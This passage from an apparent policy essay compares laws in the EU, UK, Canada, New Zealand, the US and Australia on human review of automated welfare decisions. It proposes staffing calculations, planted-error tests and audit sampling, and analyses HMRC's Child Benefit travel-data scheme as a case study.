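The draft also treats the design of the screen as part of the legal question. A red risk score may suggest fraud where there is none, and a choice between "yes" and "no" can rule out a solution that a caseworker would once have found. The decision becomes more automated as people have to adapt more to the algorithm.

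The formal power to override a result isn't enough if staff are afraid to use it. The draft says a trainer in Poland warned job office staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. This is another reason to doubt that Poland's low override rate reflected agreement with the tool. The authority wants reviewers to be able to reject a result without fear of punishment, while managers still check the quality of their work.

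It sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it suggests two ways to check whether review works. A manager can count how often reviewers reject the tool's results, or give reviewers deliberately wrong results and see whether they notice. Planting errors is the better test, because an override rate alone is weak evidence. Both methods are suggestions, so an agency that never tries either has not broken the law for that reason alone.

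### The AI Act's duties for makers and users

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies that make them and the agencies that use them, whether or not a person takes the final decision. It doesn't ban fully automated benefit decisions.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. According to the Act's preamble, people who apply for such help usually depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority. The list doesn't name child protection. A score used to decide which families an agency investigates isn't a judgment of eligibility for a benefit, so a European version of the Allegheny tool might fall outside this category, although its mistakes could do more harm than those of many benefit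 tools.

Some tools on the list can be exempt from the high-risk label, for example if they only do preparatory work for somebody else's assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile people. A council might use the exemption for a language model that summarises home visits, even though an omission in the summary can determine what the social worker decides.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least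 six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

These rules do not require a person to examine every case. However, an agency must comply with both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. A supervisor who watches a benefits system and can halt it might satisfy Article 14, but Article 22 still prohibits the system's individual decisions unless an exception applies.

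These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and the other listed uses. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) notes that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

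Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the duties apply.

The European Parliament and Council also weakened a duty that matters for reviewers. Makers and users of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but not before the end of 2027.

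### Britain's move from a ban to permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's ban after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the ban in February 2026. An agency may now let software make significant decisions alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

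Under the ban, the agency had to find an exception before it automated anything. Now a claimant who gets a wrong result has to notice it and ask for a person to review it, and most people who could appeal against a benefit decision never do.

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data. Software may make a significant decision from such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Mrs Novak's care assessment, which relies on her medical records, would therefore have more protection in Britain than a calculation of housing support.

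A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how much profiling contributed to the result. Ministers can also specify in regulations which kinds of involvement are meaningful. They could use this power to accept or rule out a quick click on "approve".

### Canada's levels and New Zealand's standard

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department fills in a questionnaire before it introduces a system that makes or supports decisions about clients, and the score places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specified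 points and a person must make the final decision.

The link to harm is sensible, but the scoring can undermine it. The questionnaire rates the system's impact separately from the department's precautions, such as consultation and data checks. If the precautions score at least 80%, the department may take 15% off the impact score. Level III begins just above 50%, so a system that scores 58% for impact would fall to level II with good enough precautions. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even though a wrong refusal would do as much harm as before.

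The directive also does not apply to much of social work, because the provinces run child protection and most social assistance. It covers federal programmes such as employment insurance.

New Zealand's welfare ministry, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), has set its own rules for automated decisions. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* calls a decision automated if it has "no substantial human involvement", a phrase it doesn't define further. The standard applies when such a decision could affect somebody's support, obligations or sanctions, and only the chief executive can approve an exception.

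Under its rules, the ministry may automate decisions that need judgement once it has identified the legal risks and the manager responsible has dealt with or accepted them. This is more permissive than Canada's rule for high-impact decisions. But the ministry must publish which decisions it automates and explain how, monitor the results, and review compliance at least every three years.

If the ministry can't sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process, it must add substantial human involvement. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the standard's monitoring duties no longer apply. This seems the wrong way round, because a process with known bias needs more monitoring, and Green's review gives little reason to expect that adding a person will remove the bias.

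### American rules by programme and by state

The United States has no general law like Article 22 of the GDPR. Constitutional due process entitles people to a hearing before an agency cuts off their welfare, but it doesn't require a person to make the original decision.

White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, set rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats an AI system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a test similar to the European court's "determining role". Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, suitable human oversight, trained operators and, where appropriate, human review and appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which decide most Medicaid and food aid claims.

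For food aid, federal law requires states to use public employees hired under merit rules to certify that applicants are eligible. The rule is far older than today's tools, but it still keeps a public employee involved in each decision. That employee may have only a few minutes to look at what the software has prepared.

New York came closer to a general rule. Its LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally let state agencies use automated systems in public assistance only under continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use and be able to approve, refuse or change its decisions. If an assessment found biased results, the agency had to stop using the system. But an amendment in February 2025 narrowed the Act largely to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of tools used in employment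 decisions. Other legislatures could still use the original text as a model, but it now gives New Yorkers on benefits little protection.

A 2023 Connecticut law requires an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and assessments of their impact. The inventory helps outsiders find out which tools exist, but the law doesn't require a person to examine any case.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a new legal framework for automated government decisions. It called for a clear route to review, plain explanations on agencies' websites, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

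The first general duty from Australia's reforms is much narrower. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information it uses. Such a general description wouldn't have told the shop worker that her A$5,850 debt had been calculated from an average. The duty also doesn't require anyone to check a debt before the letter goes out.

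Under Australian law, an automated decision may not count as a legal decision if no person made it. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer had used software to generate a letter that appeared to cancel a man's interest charges. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a legal decision because no officer had gone through the mental process of making one, so the taxpayer couldn't rely on it. Social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as if the head of the department had made it. The decision is then valid and open to appeal even if no person has thought about it.

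The health department reads the aged care rules as binding assessors to the tool's result, so on its reading the law restricts human judgement.

### How a nominal reviewer escapes the rules

Several of these rules stop applying once a person takes part. In the EU, Article 22 does not apply if caseworkers meaningfully review each result, so claimants lose their right under it to have another person step in. Britain's new safeguards and the New Zealand ministry's standard also stop applying. An agency therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer and to describe her role as generously as it can. If she confirms 84 results a day and never phones anybody, claimants lose the protections meant for automated decisions and get very little human judgement.

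The words "meaningful" and "substantial" are meant to prevent this, but somebody has to prove that the review fell short. The claimant sees only a letter with an official's name on it. She doesn't know how long the official spent on her file or how often he rejects the tool's results. The agency could find out from its own records, but none of these rules clearly requires it to measure whether its reviewers correct more errors than they cause.

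The lists of what a reviewer needs also omit time. The AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support, and New York's original definition required understanding, training and authority. Even a well-trained reviewer with full power to override needs time to find out about Mrs Novak's daughter.

The AI Act partly avoids the problem because its duties for high-risk systems still apply when a person signs the decision. Legislators elsewhere could do the same and require explanation, monitoring and testing for any tool that strongly influences a decision. Agencies could not then avoid these duties by adding a person who only approves the tool's output.

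### The rules side by side

| Rule | Degree it forbids or allows | When a person must act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Forbids serious decisions by software alone, including scores that in practice settle them, unless an exception applies | Before the decision takes effect; under an exception, when the claimant asks | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest; complaint to a regulator or court |
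| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allows every degree if people can oversee the system | While the agency uses the system, from December 2027 for new benefit tools | Explanation of the tool's role; complaint to the supervising authority |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allows full automation, with tight limits for health and other sensitive data | When the claimant asks | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and contest |
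| Canada's federal directive | Allows full automation at levels I and II, forbids it at III and IV | Before the final decision at levels III and IV | Existing appeals, which the department must explain |
| New Zealand's welfare standard | Allows full automation after checks | When somebody challenges the decision, or when the ministry can't control bias | Review by a person who can look beyond the automated step |
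| US memorandum M-25-21 | Allows every degree in federal agencies, with safeguards for high-impact uses | As suits the use | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
| US food aid law | Forbids certification without a public employee | When the state decides eligibility | A hearing |
| New York's Act as first signed | Allowed automation of public assistance only under meaningful human review | Throughout the system's use | An end to any system that an assessment found biased |
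| Australia's Privacy Act from 10 December 2026 | Allows every degree | Never | Disclosure in a privacy policy, plus ordinary appeals |
| Australia's Aged Care Rules, as the department reads them | Make the tool's funding level binding | When the assessor enters the answers | A request for reconsideration within 28 days |

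## How to set the degree of human control for a given tool

The law usually leaves an agency several rungs of the ladder to choose from. An agency can choose by asking six questions in order, separately for each result the tool can produce:

1. Is the rule behind the tool lawful, and does the tool measure what the rule is about? If not, the agency should not use it on any rung.
2. What does each kind of error cost, and who bears the cost? The more an error costs, the more a caseworker's review is worth.
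3. Can the agency undo the error? If it can't, a caseworker has to act before the result takes effect.
4. Does the caseworker know relevant facts that the tool lacks? If so, she needs the power to enter her own result, because confirming or rejecting the tool's figure isn't enough.
5. Can the person affected contest the result with new evidence, and without losing money while she waits? If so, human review can come after the decision.
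6. Do staff have time for the review that the other answers call for? If not, the agency should use the tool on fewer cases.

Staff time is the last factor to consider because it doesn't affect how much harm a mistake does. An agency that starts with staffing costs will tend to choose the level of human control it can afford and then play down the risks.

Human review can't make up for an invalid tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for the EU's own institutions, says an agency should not launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This is good advice for tools whose results staff have to keep correcting, but it isn't a reason to reject triage, which is designed to pass hard cases to people.

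The answer to the question about extra facts can also favour less human control. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites the meta-analysis by Vaccaro's group, which found that when the AI alone outperformed people alone, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. If a caseworker sees only the records that the software used, and the software produces more accurate results from them, an override will probably add mistakes.

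### Granting and refusing

One tool can need different degrees of human control for different decisions. A wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant, so the software might grant claims on its own but leave refusals to a caseworker.

The later checks should differ too. Appeals can reveal some wrongful refusals, but the agency has to look for mistaken grants itself.

On a child abuse hotline, it isn't safe to automate either the decision to investigate a report or the decision to screen it out. A mistake in either can do serious harm, and a child left in danger won't appeal the decision.

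### The number of reviewers

If a system produces 1,000 results a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. The agency therefore needs about 24 reviewers working seven hours each. If 15% of staff are ill or on leave on a typical day, it has to employ about 28.

Eight reviewers can spend about three minutes on each result. If they take ten minutes instead, they finish 336 results and leave 664 for the next day. After 20 working days, more than 13,000 people are waiting.

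The formal degree of automation is the same with eight reviewers as with 24, because a person still confirms every result. An agency with eight reviewers should instead choose the 336 results that most need human review, and either automate the rest or produce fewer of them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends a maximum workload for each shift, which here would be 42 results per reviewer. Reviewers should have no other duties while reviewing and should get a break after especially demanding decisions. For high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing someone's funds, the checklist calls for two people to review the case independently. Reviewing all 1,000 results this way would take about 48 reviewers, so an agency can staff it only for a minority of cases.

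### Testing whether oversight works

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. An agency can check many of them in its own office:

| Mistaken assumption | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The software will hand over unusual cases | Enter invented unusual cases and see which ones it keeps |
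| The tool doesn't influence the reviewer's judgement | Have a colleague decide the same cases without seeing the tool's result |
| The reviewer has real authority to disagree | Find out how managers treated the last ten people who did |
| Explanations help her oversee the tool | Compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without them |
| She is able to do the task | Plant wrong results and count how many she catches |
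| Her aims fit the task | Look at what her manager rewards, such as speed or savings |

A benefits office could test its reviewers by planting errors, much as airports test luggage screeners. Airport software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into luggage scans and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. The office could mix 40 wrong results into a month's work and stop them before any letter goes out. If reviewers catch 30, the office can be fairly confident that they catch between 60% and 86% of such errors. It also has to count the correct results they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

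The planted errors should resemble the real ones. A wrong sum tests only whether reviewers check the arithmetic. To test whether reviewers would discover a problem like Mrs Novak's, the office could invent an applicant whose file doesn't mention that her daughter has moved. A colleague would answer the phone as the applicant, so reviewers would learn about the move only if they called.

Blind second decisions show how strongly the tool influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers who see the tool's result change it in 4 of 200 cases, while colleagues who decide the same cases without seeing it reach a different result in 30. A panel of senior staff, not told which answers came from the tool, prefers the colleague's answer in 12 of those 30 cases and the tool's in 18. If the panel is right, the reviewers missed at least eight of the tool's errors. But the colleagues made more mistakes than the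 tool, so the office should keep the tool and find out what the 12 cases have in common.

Random audits cover the cases that software decides alone. The checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, but the number of files matters more than the percentage. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn files are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if an auditor finds no errors in 300 files, the error rate is probably below 1%. In an office with 200 cases, a 10% sample is 20 files, and finding no errors in them is compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. In an office with 200,000 cases, a 10% sample is 20,000 files, far more than an auditor needs to estimate the overall error rate.

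Auditors should sample refusals separately, since a random sample of 300 results may contain only a few refusals. As the European Data Protection Supervisor points out, an error may already have done harm by the time an audit finds it, and an audit doesn't help people whose files weren't in the sample. Audits are therefore a better safeguard for approvals than for refusals.

These tests protect people only if a bad result has consequences. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that when appeals repeatedly succeed, an organisation should fix the process as well as the individual decisions. An agency can write down in advance which results will stop the system, for example a detection rate below 70% for two months running or an audit that finds more than 2% of refusals wrong. The Supervisor's checklist also gives reviewers authority to halt the whole system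 without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault.

The agency has to decide beforehand what happens to claimants while the tool is stopped. If stopping a benefits system means that nobody gets paid, reviewers will be afraid to stop it. Paying everyone the previous month's amount would be much safer.

### A risk matrix for comparison

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a shorter procedure. They rate how much a system influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, each as low, medium or high. Together, the ratings give a risk level. At the highest level, a person decides and the software only advises. At medium and medium-high risk, a person approves each result. Below that, the software acts alone while people monitor it.

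Their method is quick, and it ties the level of oversight to the potential harm. It also accounts for whether anyone would catch an error before it did damage, which an agency could usefully consider when it asks whether an error can be undone.

But the matrix doesn't account for what the reviewer knows or how much time she has. It also rates a whole system at once, so it can't easily separate grants from refusals. Kela's software for sorting attachments largely determines where each document goes, and a mistake usually does little harm. The matrix rates this combination of high influence and low consequence as medium risk, so a person would have to approve more than 16 million attachments a year.

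Kandikatla and Radeljić say that monitoring may be enough for fraud detection in finance. That may be true of software that only alerts an investigator, but a flag that stops somebody's rent money would score high on both their scales. An agency therefore shouldn't copy the recommendation just because its own tool also detects fraud. The ratings are also less exact than they look. They say that credit approval typically needs a person to approve each result, but in their worked example on bank loans, a person makes the decision itself.

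Afroogh and colleagues instead consider both risk and complexity. When a task is risky and complex, they want software to challenge the person's decision. A screener who planned to dismiss a report would then see the strongest reasons for investigating it. This could catch hasty decisions, unless screeners explain the challenge away, as the Douglas County teams mostly did with surprising scores.

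### Two invented tools

A city has two tools for its housing benefit. One checks 1,000 renewals a day against tax and rent records. The other looks for claimants who may have moved out. It flags a claim and suspends the €300 monthly payment if the home uses very little electricity for three months.

| Question | Automatic renewal | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule lawful and the tool valid? | Yes, the law sets an income limit and the tax records show income | Doubtful, because the law requires residence and the tool measures electricity |
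| What do errors cost? | A wrong renewal costs the city some money; a wrong cut may cost a family its home | A wrong suspension may cost a family its home; a missed case costs the city €300 a month |
| Can the city undo them? | Usually for renewals, but not reliably for cuts | Not reliably, because back pay arrives after the rent is due |
| Does the caseworker know more? | Seldom, if nothing has changed | Yes, if she phones or checks other records |
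| Can the claimant contest the result? | Yes, and the city can keep paying her meanwhile | Only after the money has stopped |
| Is there time for review? | Yes, for about 300 cases a day | Yes, for about 12 cases a day |

### The automatic renewal

The software can handle 700 of the 1,000 renewals alone because the records support the same amount or more. It passes the other 300, where the records are incomplete or suggest a cut, to a caseworker, who can enter her own figure. The city keeps paying the old amount until the caseworker decides. If a claimant doesn't answer a letter, somebody tries to reach her before the payment stops.

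Eight caseworkers have 3,360 minutes a day between them, and the 300 cases take 3,000 of those at ten minutes each. The remaining 360 minutes are enough to audit 18 automatic renewals, at twenty minutes each because the auditor starts from scratch. In a month the city audits 360 files, enough to notice if the software is making more than a few mistakes.

If one caseworker is ill, the other seven can handle only 294 cases. The remaining six cases wait a day, and nobody loses money.

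### The fraud flag

The flag, as designed, is not a reliable sign of fraud. A home may use little electricity because nobody lives there, but also because the claimant is in hospital or can't afford to heat it. A tool that treats low use as evidence of fraud will flag some of the poorest tenants.

The flag might still be useful as an advisory tool if a trial shows that it finds absent claimants much better than chance. A caseworker would check other records, phone the claimant and give her a month to reply while the city went on paying. If the caseworker still thought the claimant had left, a second caseworker would decide independently before the payments stopped. Each flag takes the first caseworker 45 minutes and the second 20, so two caseworkers can handle 12 a day. The city should then act on no more than 12 flags a day, however many the software produces.

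A month's notice has a price, because the city pays some people who have no right to the money. Let q be the share of flags that are right, B the monthly benefit and H the harm that a month's delay does to an eligible family. For every 100 flags, notice costs the city 100 × q × B. Immediate suspension costs eligible families 100 × (1 − q) × H. Notice is therefore worthwhile when

H > B × q / (1 − q)

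If 95% of flags were right, the delay would have to do €5,700 of harm to justify giving notice. At 61%, the threshold is about €470, and at 39% it is about €190. Arrears charges and borrowing could easily cost a poor family that much. The thresholds are lower if the city can recover some of the money later.

The last two percentages come from a real scheme run by HMRC, Britain's tax office. HMRC pays Child Benefit, which normally requires the claimant to live in the country, and it used Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that these claimants were still employed. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended 3,656 payments and found 61% of the claimants ineligible.

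When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff weren't available, so it used temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed it only later. It suspended 23,794 payments before asking the claimants anything. Many of those who had flown within Europe got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

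Some people who lost payments had cancelled their trips, and others had flown from Northern Ireland and come home by land through the Republic. By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible, according to its chief executive (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. HMRC thinks the share of ineligible claimants fell because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone, so some of the 14,400 may have been ineligible.

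HMRC told the auditors that it didn't automate any of these decisions. Staff suspended each payment by hand, but without the payroll check they had little chance of noticing that a match was wrong.

HMRC also lacked a trigger for stopping. It realised around the middle of October that it had to act, yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened about 5,200 new enquiries, the most of any week. The share of closed cases found ineligible would have been a poor trigger, because ineligible cases took longer to settle. At the end of December, that share was only 8%. It would have been better to base the trigger on a random sample of early cases, which the agency followed to the end before expanding the scheme.

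The scheme restarted in March 2026 in a form much closer to the one proposed here for the city. HMRC restored the payroll check at the start of the process, gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, and opened only 50 cases a week at first. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible. That share may change, since more than 3,400 other cases were still open.

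### Where the views still differ

Supporters of advisory tools could accept the redesigned flag but might object to the renewals, because Perron and colleagues want meaningful human oversight whenever AI helps decide eligibility. The city could respond by pointing to its audits, which check a sample of completed renewals.

Supporters of triage would probably let software dismiss flags as well as raise them. If payroll records show that a local employer paid the claimant last week, a caseworker has little to add. HMRC did something similar in late 2025, when it automatically restored 5,327 payments after a simplified payroll check.

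People who favour binding tools would worry that one caseworker accepts a phone call as proof of residence while another demands bank statements. They could list the evidence that obliges caseworkers to keep paying a claimant. The list would bind caseworkers only in the claimant's favour, so it would do less harm than a binding refusal.

Green would want evidence before launch that caseworkers and the flag work well together. Even with that evidence, he might reject the flag because it extends surveillance of poor households.

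Answering the six questions can't settle these disagreements. People can agree on every error rate and still disagree about how much harm a month without benefits does, or whether it is worth paying for a human decision that is no more accurate than the software's.

### What budget pressure does to the design

HMRC expected its scheme to prevent £14 of fraud and error for every £1 it spent, whereas the British government usually looks for at least £3. This ratio leaves out the cost to eligible families, so it makes waiting for experienced staff look like an expensive delay and giving a month's notice look like a waste of money.

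The pressure continued after the restart. The first expansion saved an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year, and Marks expects the total to fall short of the original estimate of about £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering using a longer period of travel data. In 2025 the longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences from before their child was born. HMRC says it will exclude absences that predate the claim.

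Reviewers feel such pressure too. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A caseworker whose manager counts suspended payments may do the same.

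The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't staff a scheme as planned. An agency could go further and make what the system is allowed to do depend on staffing. When too few caseworkers were on duty, the city's software would keep renewing claims, but the city would not cut or suspend any payment until someone had reviewed the case. If the finance department removed half the reviewers, it would also lose about half the savings from their work, which would give it a reason to keep them.
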